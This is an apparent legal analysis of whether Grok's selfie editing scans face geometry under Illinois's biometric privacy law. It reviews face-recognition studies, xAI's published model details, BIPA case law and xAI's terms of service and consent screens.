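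A company running a chatbot also has little reason to save embeddings for long, because it can process the saved photo again if the user asks for another change the next day. Some services keep intermediate results for a while to make follow-up questions faster and cheaper, so they may discard them after an hour rather than immediately. A company could easily overlook such a temporary copy when describing what it stores, so the plaintiffs should ask about it.

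### How well editors preserve a face

Researchers usually check whether an editor preserves a likeness by running face recognition software on the original and the result. Ren and colleagues used ArcFace to compare edited faces of about 300 people with an average of several photos of each person. GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.68 for edits, and Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.62. When the models had to place a person in an entirely new picture, their scores were 0.64 and 0.50. For a rough comparison, Cooper and Farid found averages of 0.71 for the same person and 0.04 for different people, though the two studies calculated their scores somewhat differently.

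Likeness faded with repeated edits. After four edits, GPT-Image-2 fell from about 0.71 to 0.53, and Nano Banana 2 fell from 0.65 to about 0.50. With Phota's stored profile added, GPT-Image-2 fell only from 0.79 to 0.70, and Nano Banana 2 from 0.77 to 0.67. We would expect this if the ordinary versions rely on the latest picture each time and keep no lasting record of the face. Other explanations are possible, and Phota Labs has an obvious interest in showing that its profiles work. Still, the same test would be easy to run on Grok, and a steep decline would be modest evidence that Grok doesn't use a stored template.

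Cooper and Farid tested Grok, but on a different task. Their study came after a masked federal agent in Minnesota shot and killed a civilian. Social media users asked Grok to remove the agent's mask, and the face it invented led people to misidentify the agent as the publisher of a local newspaper. To see how reliable such pictures are, Cooper and Farid cut off the lower half of photos of faces and asked three chatbots to complete them.

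Grok's faces scored 0.51 on average against the originals, about the same as Gemini's 0.52 and well above ChatGPT's 0.34, though Grok completed only 80 faces while the other two completed 400. A score of 0.51 would pass a threshold strict enough to allow only one false match in a million. But high scores were easier to get in this test because Grok could see the upper half of the same photo, with the same pose and lighting. The researchers also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photos of US senators, then compared the results with separate portraits. The averages were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini, and at the same strict threshold ArcFace failed to match about half of the faces. The researchers did not include Grok in that test.

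Grok evidently carried over enough of the visible eyes and brows for ArcFace to detect a resemblance. The study does not suggest that Grok identified anyone, and the only templates it documents are ones the researchers computed with ArcFace and a second recognition model.

### What xAI has published about Grok

Grok launched in November 2023 and gained the ability to interpret pictures on X in October 2024. On December 9, 2024, xAI announced Aurora, a model that could generate images and edit ones that users supplied, and said the editing feature would follow soon. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained to predict the next token in mixed sequences of text and images. A mixture-of-experts network contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. xAI said it trained Aurora on billions of examples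 from the internet.

An autoregressive model of this kind can edit a selfie without computing a template, and xAI's announcement mentioned no face detector or face recognition model. I put only a little weight on the omission, since a short product announcement would probably leave out such a component even if Grok used one.

Less is public about Grok Imagine, the newer tool for images and video, which reached paying users in August 2025. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the January 28 announcement opening the tool to outside developers, compares its speed, price and quality with competitors' products but does not describe its architecture. It is therefore unclear whether Grok Imagine descends from Aurora or is a different kind of model. Version 1.0 followed at the start of February, according to TechSpot (2026). It accepts text along with images or video and produces clips with sound, according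 to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

Developers can give Grok Imagine up to three source images for a single edit. An example in xAI's documentation combines separate pictures of a man, a woman and a puppy into one scene in a park. To do this well, the model has to keep the man's features separate from the woman's, but it doesn't have to identify either person. It presumably processes the puppy in the same way.

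That date needs confirmation from a better source. If it is right, most of the selfies at issue probably date from after it, so Grok Imagine is more likely than Aurora to have processed them.

Grok appears to answer questions about pictures the way other multimodal models do. In April 2025, its developer interface divided each image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, added one extra tile, and counted 256 tokens for each. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels would have used five tiles, or 1,280 tokens. xAI's current documentation, *Image Understanding*, last updated in May 2026, shows how a developer sends a picture and a question together to Grok 4.7. It limits each image to 20 mebibytes but does not explain how the model processes the image internally.

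The same page advises developers who send images not to store their request history on xAI's servers, because the request may otherwise fail. xAI's systems can evidently keep a history of requests and responses in some cases. But the advice is meant to prevent errors, and it applies to developers, whom xAI may treat differently from people who use the Grok app. Storing a request that contains a selfie means storing a photograph, which is different from storing a template.

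xAI's technical announcements leave it unclear whether selfies that users upload go into training later models. The company's terms and privacy policy govern what it may do with them. Even a policy that permits training on photos would not reveal whether xAI computes face templates along the way, for example to group pictures of the same person or to remove duplicates.

### Where a separate face-processing step could run

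The most important unknown is whether Grok runs separate face detection or face matching software on an uploaded selfie and, if so, whether xAI keeps the output. In the part MediaPost quotes, Padilla's complaint alleges that Grok captured biometrics through some form of automatic locating. If he means that Grok located his face or points on it, he is describing the detection and landmark steps of a recognition system. His lawyers may have technical evidence for this, or they may have inferred it from the pictures Grok returned.

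Such software might run in the editor itself, as it does in InstantID, or, perhaps more likely, in a safety filter. TechSpot reported that X introduced safeguards against sexualized images of real people after users had made large numbers of them with Grok. A filter for that purpose might only check whether a photo contains a person, which requires a detector but no template. It might estimate the person's age, to protect children. Or it might compare the face with those of celebrities, which would require computing a template for every face it checked, including those of ordinary users.

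xAI could also run face recognition after an edit, to confirm that the person in the new picture still resembles the one in the old picture. That would require two templates, one from the selfie and one from the result, but the software could delete both as soon as it had a score.

Outsiders can't tell from using Grok whether it has a hidden face-recognition step, because a very good image editor without one may produce nearly identical pictures. The plaintiffs would need a list of every program that runs when someone uploads a selfie, what each program writes to memory or disk, and how long that data is kept. The list would have to cover the dates at issue in the case, since xAI has changed its image models at least once and may have added or removed filters several times since.

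## Whether processing a selfie counts as a scan of face geometry

BIPA excludes photographs from the data it protects but covers a "scan of hand or face geometry". A selfie is a photograph, so Wilson and Padilla have to show that xAI's software made a scan from it. Federal judges in Illinois have agreed for years that a company can scan a face from a photo. They disagree about what separates a scan from other ways of processing a picture, and about who, if anyone, must be able to identify the person from the result. No court is known to have ruled on whether a generative image editor makes a scan.

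### Scans made from photographs

The leading early decision is *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017), from the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, which covers Chicago. Joseph Weiss had a Google Photos account and had taken about 21 pictures of himself. Lindabeth Rivera had no account, but someone else's Android phone had uploaded about 11 pictures of her. Both alleged that Google located their faces, measured the contours to make templates, and used the templates to group other pictures of them.

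Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that BIPA covers only scans of a person who is physically present. Since "biometric information" does not include anything derived from photographs, Google reasoned that BIPA must also exclude face measurements taken from them.

Judge Edmond Chang disagreed. The definition of "biometric identifier" lists kinds of data but doesn't restrict how a company obtains them, and a fingerprint is still a fingerprint whether it is in ink or in a digital image. Chang read "biometric identifier" to mean a set of measurements of a body part, whether they are taken from a picture or from the person directly. He added that Google would not have violated the Act if it had stored the photos without measuring the faces, just as a journalist can record someone's voice without making a voiceprint.

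Chang had to accept the plaintiffs' description of the software as true, and he said discovery might show that Google was doing something the Act does not cover. The court never decided that point. In December 2018 it ended the case because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury that federal courts require, according to the National Law Review.

Seven months later, Judge Joan Gottschall of the Northern District of Illinois followed Chang's reading in *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2017). Alejandro Monroy, who lived in Florida and did not use the photo site Shutterfly, alleged that a user in Chicago had uploaded his picture. He said Shutterfly made a template of his face and asked the user for a name, and the user typed "Alex Monroy". Shutterfly argued that everything else on the Act's list requires the person to be present. Gottschall pointed to reports of people copying fingerprints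 and irises from photographs. She also noted that in 2016 a state senator had proposed limiting the Act to in-person scans, and that the proposal had stalled within a day.

Part of her opinion helps xAI. She thought it clear that data taken from a photo can only be a "biometric identifier", not "biometric information". If other judges agree, Wilson can't rely on the Act's broader language about information that a company has "converted" from an identifier, and would have to show that the numbers Grok computes are themselves a scan of face geometry. Chang seems to have read the Act more broadly, since he wrote that it still applies after a company converts an identifier into another form, as long as the result can identify the person.

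Courts have repeatedly rejected the argument that the photograph exclusion protects face data taken from photos. Inside Privacy reports that a judge did so in the litigation against Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from pictures it copied from the web. xAI is therefore unlikely to win merely by pointing out that selfies are photographs, and would have a better chance arguing that Grok never measures the face.

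### The image hash in Martell

That argument succeeded for X in *Martell v. X Corp.*, a case in the Northern District of Illinois. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself to X, which ran it through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. PhotoDNA reduces an image to a short signature called a hash and compares it with those of other images to find copies. Martell alleged that hashing a picture with a face in it necessarily involves scanning the face.

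Judge Harjani replied that this does not follow, because a hash could represent the whole picture without measuring anything in it. He contrasted Martell's complaint with Rivera's, which described software that found her face and recorded its distinct measurements. If PhotoDNA had scanned the faces in a photo and saved the results in the hash, he wrote, the hash could be a biometric identifier.

Harjani also held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone. He relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and on the consent rules, asking how a company could notify a person it could not identify. The second reason is weak when someone uploads a selfie, because xAI can show a notice to whoever is using Grok without knowing who they are.

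Harjani let Martell try again with a more detailed complaint, and lawyers in newer cases have had two years to study what was missing. Padilla's allegation about automatic locating, which MediaPost quotes, closely resembles Monroy's complaint, which said that Shutterfly "automatically located" his face and analyzed its contours. If Padilla's lawyers borrowed the wording because Monroy's complaint survived, that was sensible, but the wording would then be weak evidence of how Grok works.

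### Facebook's face signatures in Zellmer

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in a photo, cropped and aligned it, and computed a string of numbers that the company called a face signature. The software compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it found a match. Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had none of Zellmer.

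In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in California, ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta. It held that a biometric identifier must be on BIPA's list and must also be able to identify someone. BIPA therefore does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone.

The judges then considered a Facebook product manager's statement that the numbers in a signature did not correspond to facial features or the distances between them, that no one could work backward from them, and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer answered that a signature could be used to predict a person's age and gender and that it included the coordinates of the face in the photo. The court found this evidence far from sufficient. Knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population, and the software had once matched Zellmer to a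 woman.

xAI will certainly cite this ruling, but it has several limits. The court decided the case after discovery, on a thin response from the plaintiff. Mintz (2024), a law firm, suggests that the judges were especially persuaded by the evidence that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature. Researchers have since shown that they can rebuild recognizable faces from some face recognition embeddings, so a plaintiff with a good expert could contest a similar statement from xAI.

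The signature could not identify Zellmer partly because Facebook had no stored template to compare it with. The same kind of signature could identify a Facebook user who had a template, which was how the feature suggested names. The numbers may have been equally distinctive in both cases.

A judge in Illinois does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit. Law professor Eric Goldman noted in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024) that courts don't ordinarily treat the Ninth Circuit as the leading expert on an Illinois statute. He expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts adopted the Ninth Circuit's view, and thought a higher court might have to step in if they did not.

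### Who must be able to identify the person

Judges often say that data must be "capable of identifying" someone without saying who must be able to make the identification. In *Hazlitt v. Apple*, an early stage of the suit over its Photos app, Apple argued that BIPA did not apply because the company did not actually use its face scans to identify people. The court rejected this argument in 2020 and held that it is enough if the data could be used that way. According to the law firm Troutman, Judge Rosenstengel had already held in a case against Maverick Transportation that a plaintiff need not allege that the company used the data for identification.

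Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom*, a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, found that lower courts since *Zellmer* have tended to ask only whether the company that collected the data can identify people. Under that rule, a shop that keeps face templates of its visitors but can't identify them would win, even if a data broker with a large collection of named photos could identify them from the templates.

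Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could identify the person. Otherwise, she says, a company could collect face data without names, pass it to another company that has the names, and escape liability for the collection. After a leak, a thief might also have identifying information that the original company lacked.

The Act's wording somewhat supports her. It defines "confidential and sensitive information" as personal information that "can be used to uniquely identify" someone, without specifying by whom. The Ninth Circuit relied on that definition when it decided that biometric identifiers must be capable of identifying someone. xAI's best reply is that a company knows what its own systems can do but can't know what every outsider might do with the data. With enough outside information, someone might identify a person from ordinary data, so the requirement would exclude very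 little.

Neither the Illinois Supreme Court nor the legislature had resolved this question when Ferrero wrote. Her rule would help the Grok plaintiffs if xAI made templates without ever building software to match them, but not much if Grok made no distinctive measurement.

### How judges have treated other technologies

Companies also use face and voice software for purposes other than recognizing people. *Martell* discusses most of the rulings below, as do Maatman and colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports the more recent Northwestern decision.

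| Technology | Case | Result on the motion to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| AI voice assistant for customers | *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022) | Allowed to proceed |
| Comparison of an ID photo with another photo | *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022) | Allowed to proceed |
| Detection of fevers and face masks | *Trio v. Turing Video* (2022) | Allowed to proceed |
| Check of passport photo requirements | *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* (2023) | Allowed to proceed |
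| Virtual try-on of products | *Clarke v. Aveda* (2023), *Castelaz v. Estée Lauder* (2024) | Dismissed |
| Sharing of event photos | *Hooks v. CloudSpotter and Northwestern* (2026) | Dismissed, with a chance to amend |

The CVS case helps Wilson because checking a passport photo is a lot like asking Grok to analyze a selfie. In both, the software examines a picture at the customer's request and reports on it. The try-on rulings hurt his case because two judges dismissed the claims even though the software has to find a face's features to put makeup in the right place.

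The plaintiff's level of technical detail seems to matter. Carpenter alleged that the McDonald's assistant extracted pitch, volume and duration from customers' voices, and that the company used the data to identify individuals. Berg (2026) reports in *Northwestern Escapes Event-Photos Biometric Suit, For Now* that Hooks did not adequately allege that the event-photo platform collected biometric identifiers, but that the judge gave him a chance to add detail.

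Even ordinary face recognition software may not scan face "geometry". Maatman and colleagues point out that the systems in use when Illinois passed BIPA measured landmarks, while newer ones compute templates with a neural network. In 2018, opposing experts disagreed about whether Facebook's AI system scanned face geometry, and a federal judge in California left the question to a jury. Facebook settled before a jury decided it.

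### The 2026 rulings

The most relevant 2026 ruling on identification concerns voices. In a decision unsealed on June 25, a federal judge in California refused to end an Illinois woman's suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge found it still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way capable of identifying her. The ruling did not establish that Meta made a voiceprint. But because federal trial judges in California must follow *Zellmer*, it suggests that a plaintiff with the right evidence can proceed despite that decision.

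A February ruling on Meta's Messenger filters has attracted attention because the technology is closer to Grok's. The filters can make someone look younger or like a cat. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used face geometry to model users' faces and track their expressions in real time. In *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks*, Swift (2026) explains that Judge Rosenstengel held that Illinois law governed the suit instead of California's. She did not decide whether a filter scans a face. She had earlier let the case continue because a federal children's privacy law did not override BIPA. Meta says that it neither stores biometric data nor uses it to identify people, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. If she rules on that defense, her decision could be a useful guide for the Grok case.

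Rosenstengel is also the judge in the Apple Photos case. When she certified the class in June, she wrote that the plaintiffs had provided enough evidence to show that Apple collected faceprints, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Certification did not decide whether Apple broke the law. Apple contends that it has no access to the numbers its app computes and that nobody can use them to find a user's name, Cult of Mac reported. The main class covers phone users, and two smaller ones cover people whose data allegedly reached Apple through iCloud or a newer feature that runs on its servers.

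The difference between phones and servers became more important in August, when the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, ruled for Samsung. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the court read "collect", "capture", "obtain" and "possession" as requiring control over the data. Samsung supplied the phones and the software that made face templates, but the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that it controlled the templates stored on their devices. The judges compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps artists draw what they see.

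This could hurt the main group in the Apple case, but it probably won't help xAI much. A Grok user sends the selfie to xAI, which runs the model on servers it controls. Unless Grok processes faces on the user's phone, xAI would struggle to argue that any scan was beyond its control. If discovery showed that the Grok app measured faces on the phone and kept the results there, xAI could make that argument, because federal trial judges in Illinois have to follow the Samsung ruling.

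None of these decisions concerns a generative model, and the next one that does may not settle what counts as a scan. According to Law360, Meta told an Illinois judge in November that the plaintiffs in an AI training suit can't show that it used their photos, and that its financial services subsidiary makes it exempt from BIPA. The judge could accept either argument without considering what a model does with a face. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* describes a similar case, about virtual try-on of glasses, which the Seventh Circuit decided in July. The seller, Gunnar Optiks, relied on an exemption and did not dispute that facial geometry is a biometric identifier.

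### If Grok computes only general embeddings

Suppose that Grok processes a face in the same way as the rest of the picture and runs no separate face software.

xAI's best argument is that computers turn every picture into numbers. A phone does so when it saves a selfie as a JPEG file, and the file contains everything someone would need to measure the face later. BIPA still treats the file as a photograph. By the same logic, an embedding is not a scan merely because it contains information about a face. Someone has to take the measurement. Harjani drew this line in *Martell* when he distinguished scanning a photo from scanning the faces in it.

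Wilson can answer that Grok does much more than store the picture, because it has to represent the shape of a face to redraw it. Chang wrote that the method of measurement does not matter, and Gottschall warned that a narrow reading would leave little room for the Act to adapt to new technology. Wilson could also point out that researchers found identity information in the embeddings of the image encoder CLIP. An expert might testify that the embeddings of the image patches covering a face are effectively a measurement of it.

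xAI seems to have the better side of this. The CLIP research suggests that general embeddings may be able to identify people, but a photograph can usually do that too, and the Act excludes photographs. The ability to identify someone therefore can't turn data into a scan by itself. Wilson would also have to show that Grok measured his face's geometry, and a judge who followed *Martell* might dismiss a complaint that described nothing more than general image processing. His chances would be better for a headshot than for a written answer about a haircut, because the model has to reproduce the face.

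### If a detector finds landmarks and discards them

Suppose Grok locates five landmarks (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), uses them to align the face, and then deletes them.

Wilson's argument is much easier to make here. The positions of features on a face are geometry in the ordinary sense, and software that finds them has arguably scanned the face. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, an Illinois state court applied BIPA to faceprints built from data such as the shape of the cheekbones and the distances between the eyes, nose and ears. BIPA's consent rule also doesn't depend on how long a company keeps the data. Wilson can argue that if xAI captured the measurements without a written release, deleting them a moment later did not undo the violation.

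xAI would reply that five points can't identify anyone. Each point has a horizontal and a vertical position, which makes ten numbers. Two of them are needed to describe where the face is in the picture, one its size and one its tilt. Only six are left to describe its proportions, and those change when the user smiles or turns their head. Many people would have nearly the same six. The Ninth Circuit gave little weight to Zellmer's evidence about face coordinates for a similar reason.

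The number of points that software finds on a face could matter a lot. Some face-tracking software places several hundred, which preserve far more of the face's shape than a few would. A lawyer for the plaintiffs should ask whether Grok finds any points, how many it finds, and whether it records depth.

The effect of quick deletion is unsettled. Facebook kept its signatures for a tiny fraction of a second, and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether making and deleting them that fast counted as collecting or capturing. The Samsung ruling helps Wilson somewhat, since xAI controls what happens on its servers, even if the data is there only for a moment. But xAI could argue that control means being able to do something with the data afterward, which is impossible once the data has been deleted.

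A complaint alleging these facts would have a decent chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, especially before a judge who saw the CVS case as the closest precedent. If the evidence later showed only five short-lived points, xAI would probably win before any judge who requires that the data be capable of identifying someone.

### If Grok makes and keeps a face template

If Grok computes a reusable face template and xAI keeps it, the case looks much like the ones against Google Photos and Shutterfly. Even the Ninth Circuit favors plaintiffs on such facts. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), it allowed a suit by users whose templates Facebook had allegedly made, and in *Zellmer* it called that conduct the "very substantive harm targeted by BIPA".

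xAI would have two reasonable arguments left on the meaning of a scan. It could say that a neural network's list of 512 numbers is not geometry, and ask a jury to agree. It could also say that it made the template only to preserve a likeness and never compared it with anyone else's. The second argument resembles the one Apple lost in 2020, when the court held that the data's potential use was enough.

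Accepting the geometry argument would exclude nearly all modern face recognition systems from BIPA, because they use neural networks. Judges who have stressed that the Act must keep up with new methods are unlikely to accept that result. In *Sosa*, the court found it sufficient to allege that software extracted a unique numerical representation of the shape or geometry of a face.

If xAI made a template only to check a headshot's likeness and then immediately deleted it, this would resemble Facebook's handling of face signatures. The template would be distinctive, unlike five landmarks, but xAI could argue that it had no way to connect the template to a person.

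### Whether an account name makes a face identifiable

Wilson would answer that xAI already knows who its users are. Ferrero gives names, phone numbers and email addresses as examples of the extra information companies may need to link face data to a person. Someone who opens a Grok account gives xAI at least some of this information. In the Google Photos case, Weiss's face template was linked to his Photos account, which was also linked to his Gmail account, according to a later opinion of the Northern District of Illinois (2018). The court dismissed the case for lack of injury, so it did not decide whether the link made him identifiable.

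xAI can reply that an account shows who uploaded a picture and not who is in it. People ask Grok to edit pictures of their children, their friends and celebrities. Even when the picture is a selfie, xAI knows the user's name from the login and learns nothing more about their identity from the face.

This reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose xAI recorded next to Anna's email address that she has brown hair. It couldn't use that fact to pick her out of a crowd, and nobody would call hair color a biometric identifier just because it was in a file with her name. To identify Anna by her face, xAI needs both data that distinguishes her face from other people's and a link between that data and her name, and the account supplies only the link.

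An account name therefore helps Wilson little if Grok found only five landmarks, since many people would have similar ones. It may not be enough for a claim about general embeddings either, because the plaintiffs would still have to show that the embeddings amount to a scan. The name matters much more if xAI stored a template, because xAI could then compare Anna's template with a face in a stranger's upload and identify the face as hers. If she uploaded pictures of several people, xAI would first have to work out which one was Anna, but a face that appeared in most of her uploads would be a good guess.

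xAI might say that it has never built a system to make such comparisons, so it isn't capable of them. That would be a hard argument for an AI company to win. Good face recognition models are freely available, and comparing two templates takes a few lines of code. xAI's better point is that a company with a collection of ordinary photos could run the same software, and BIPA plainly does not make every photo collection a set of biometric identifiers. Wilson can answer that the legislature excluded photographs by name and did not exclude templates.

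### Photos of other people

In principle, a friend whose picture a user uploads has the same protection as the user. Section 15(b) refers to "a person's or a customer's" data, and the Ninth Circuit read this to include people who have no relationship with the company. It rejected the lower court's view that, because getting strangers' consent would be impractical, the Act can't apply to them.

In practice the friend has a harder case. xAI may have no account, name or email address for them, so if the test is only whether xAI itself can identify them, they could lose for the same reason Zellmer did. The outcome might change if the user typed the friend's name into the prompt, as the Shutterfly user did with Monroy's, or if the friend had a Grok account and a stored template of their own. Under Ferrero's rule, the friend would need to show only that someone could identify them from the data.

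The narrower rule thus gives the least protection to people who never had a chance to read a notice. That is a good reason to prefer Ferrero's reading, though Harjani's question about how a company could notify someone it can't identify is also strongest in their case.

Wilson is suing over selfies, so he may avoid most of this by limiting the class to people who uploaded pictures of themselves. Someone would still have to separate the selfies from the other uploads. xAI's records may show which account sent a picture, but they probably don't show whether the face in it belongs to the account holder. The lawyers could ask class members to swear that they uploaded selfies, or run face recognition on the pictures, which would require the consent of the people in them.

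## Consent and Grok's terms of service

The obvious objection to Wilson's suit is that he gave Grok the photo himself. He must have known that software would process it, because he asked Grok to do that.

Section 15(b) of BIPA requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and then get a written release. xAI would have to do this even for a user who willingly uploads a selfie, because BIPA doesn't treat an upload as consent.

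In the fingerprint cases, people's willingness to be scanned counted for little. A worker who presses a finger on a time clock knows that a machine is reading it. Stacy Rosenbach's son knew this too when he was fingerprinted at Six Flags, but the Illinois Supreme Court still let the claim over his fingerprint go ahead. A Grok user knows less than either of them, because they can't see whether Grok measures the face in the picture.

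xAI's argument is strongest against someone who types "what shape is my face?" That person has asked in writing for an assessment of their face's geometry. But they still haven't learned how long xAI will keep any measurements or whether it will use them for something else.

The Act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. Ticking a box under a clear notice would almost certainly be enough for a release. Illinois began accepting electronic signatures before Grok could interpret or edit users' pictures, so xAI could have used a checkbox for every selfie in the case. Sending the photo is a much weaker form of agreement, because the user intends to get a headshot, not to sign anything.

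The notice can be short too. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes one from Walmart about virtual eyeglasses. In one sentence, Walmart tells customers that it will use any biometric data it collects to show them wearing the frames, and will delete the data within 48 hours. In a notice for people who give it photos to improve AI images of themselves, Meta discloses that it makes face embeddings, apparently to check that the photos show the same person, and deletes them within seconds. Users also waive any BIPA claim over this.

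xAI may have had a good reason not to show a notice like these. If Grok makes no face scan, xAI doesn't need a release, and a notice announcing a scan would be false. Consent therefore matters only if the plaintiffs can prove a scan. If they can, xAI will need to find a release somewhere in its existing documents.

### What xAI's terms and privacy policy contain

The October 27 consumer terms apply to Grok's own website and apps, while X's terms apply to Grok inside X. The table compares the October terms and related documents with section 15(b).

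| What section 15(b) requires | Closest wording from xAI | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice that the company is collecting or storing biometric data | Users may provide images, and grant rights in any person's "image, likeness, voice" | No mention of face geometry or biometric data |
| The specific purpose | xAI may use content "for any purpose" | The purpose is not specific |
| How long the company will keep and use the data | A perpetual right to store content, with deletion within about 30 days if the user asks | No end date unless the user acts |
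| A written release from the person in the picture | A sign-up notice that continuing means agreeing to the terms | Agreement to general terms, with nothing about a face scan |

The content license is very broad, but it may not cover a face template. It applies to users' inputs and Grok's outputs, and the October terms exclude "system metadata and logs" from the outputs. A template that Grok computed internally would be neither the user's selfie nor the finished headshot. xAI could argue that the template is a derivative work of the selfie, since the license covers derivative works. Even if that argument succeeded under contract law, no one would know that a company is measuring their face just from giving it permission to make derivative works of a photo.

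The sentence about a person's image and likeness does not appear in the April 2026 terms, which asked users only to confirm that they had the rights and permissions needed to provide their input. In the October version, users also confirm that they have obtained all "notices, permissions, and consents" that xAI needs. The change looks like an attempt to deal with pictures of people, though not necessarily with BIPA.

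Users who log in can choose whether xAI trains its models on their content. Users who don't log in grant xAI full rights to train on their content where the law permits. Either way, a training setting covers only a later use of the photo, so it isn't a release for a face scan.

xAI's privacy policy probably doesn't fill the gap. In xAI (2023), its first policy, the company listed photos among the data it collected, did not mention biometrics, and promised to keep personal information no longer than necessary. The policy in force this year includes a request that users leave personal information out of their prompts, according to ConductAtlas' *User advised not to input personal information*. That is an odd thing to ask of people using a photo editor, but it seems to be boilerplate, since ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 282 of the 352 platforms it tracks. The same policy lets xAI keep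 deleted conversations beyond 30 days for legal, compliance or safety reasons.

It is unconfirmed whether the current US policy mentions biometric data. In an addendum for European users, xAI (2025) stated that it did not aim to collect sensitive information such as "biometric scans", and asked users not to provide any. That statement supports xAI's likely position that Grok doesn't scan faces. If discovery showed that it does, the statement would hurt the company, because it is close to the opposite of the notice BIPA requires. The addendum wasn't addressed to people in Illinois.

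A privacy policy can also be a poor place for a release. The October terms describe the policy as an important document that "does not form part of these Terms", although xAI has asked users to agree to both on its sign-up screen. Section 15(a) separately requires a public schedule for destroying biometric data. xAI reserves the right to delete accounts after 120 days of inactivity, but this does not commit it to deleting them.

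### Why a user cannot sign for a friend

Suppose Anna uploads a photo of herself with her friend Ben and asks Grok to put them both in formal clothes. If Grok scans both faces, xAI needs a release from each of them or from someone with legal authority to sign for them. A parent can sign for a young child, but Anna has no authority to sign for Ben.

Anna's promise in the terms that she has everyone's consent doesn't change this, because Ben didn't make the promise and may not know the picture exists. The promise may, however, shift the cost to Anna. The terms also require users to indemnify xAI, meaning to cover its losses, for claims arising from their input, so xAI could in theory pay Ben and then demand the money from Anna. That seems unlikely, since suing customers over group photos would be bad publicity.

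Meta deals with the problem by requiring users to confirm that their photos include nobody else. That confirmation wouldn't bind Ben either, but Anna would at least know not to upload the picture.

If Ben has never used Grok, he has no contract with xAI and can ignore its rules about courts and class actions. If he has an account, xAI has a better argument, because its terms are written to cover disputes over other people's content as well as the user's own. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, faced a similar problem after she sued xAI in New York over sexualized images that she says Grok made of her. xAI sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by filing elsewhere, which she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In June the New York court enforced xAI's choice of court against St. Clair, who had conceded that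 she had seen the terms.

### The California ruling on Grok's screens

Whether xAI can use its terms against Wilson depends first on whether he agreed to them. The best evidence so far is in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, the case about tracking code on Grok's website. Austin Skaggs sued in federal court in California on May 14, 2026, on behalf of everyone in the United States who has entered queries on the site. According to Top Class Actions (2026), he alleges that Grok gives each conversation its own web address and shares that address with outside companies, even when users opt out of cookies.

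A week later, xAI asked to move the case to Texas under the forum-selection clause in its terms, which specifies the courts that will hear disputes. On August 13, Judge Beth Labson Freeman in San Jose refused. She found that neither of the two screens xAI relied on had given Skaggs reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, so he had not agreed to them. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes both screens in detail.

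Skaggs created his account in September 2025. The sign-up screen had a black background, a large white heading and four buttons, for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. A line for people who already had an account appeared under the last button. Below that was empty space, followed by a gray notice at the very bottom of the screen: "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy." The names of the two documents were white, underlined links.

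xAI called this a prominent banner directly beneath every button. Freeman answered that someone picks one button and has no reason to study the others. Even a person who chose the lowest button would next see a line meant for existing users, and would probably stop reading there. She also thought that white links barely stood out from light gray text, especially as the heading was white too and wasn't a link.

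The notice on the chat screen was no better. It read "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy", and these links weren't even underlined. xAI argued that Skaggs accepted the terms again each time he sent a message. The company said the notice was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called this "patently untrue", because the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between.

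xAI did win one point. Skaggs had opened an account when he didn't have to, then used Grok repeatedly for sensitive questions about his health and finances. Freeman thought that someone in his position should have expected some terms to apply. But xAI still had to show them clearly.

Goldman points out in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that both sides accepted that the case belonged in Texas if Skaggs had agreed to the terms. The dispute therefore depended on the layout of two web pages. A checkbox would have avoided it and, with the right sentence next to it, could also have served as a BIPA release.

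### How far the ruling helps Wilson

If a judge in Illinois reached the same conclusion about Wilson, xAI could not enforce any of the contract against him, including its choice of Texas courts and its class action waiver. It would also be very hard for xAI to treat terms he had no fair chance to notice as his written release.

The ruling doesn't bind an Illinois judge, though, and it covers only what Skaggs saw. Wilson may have seen a different sign-up screen if he used a phone app or joined after a redesign. Goldman thinks the fixes would be trivially easy, so xAI may have made them by now. If Wilson used Grok inside X, his agreement would be with X, which has a better record of enforcing its terms. Freeman distinguished a case in which X had spent a month showing users a banner about new terms. Another judge in the same district sent *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026) to Texas, although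 the plaintiff hadn't opposed the move.

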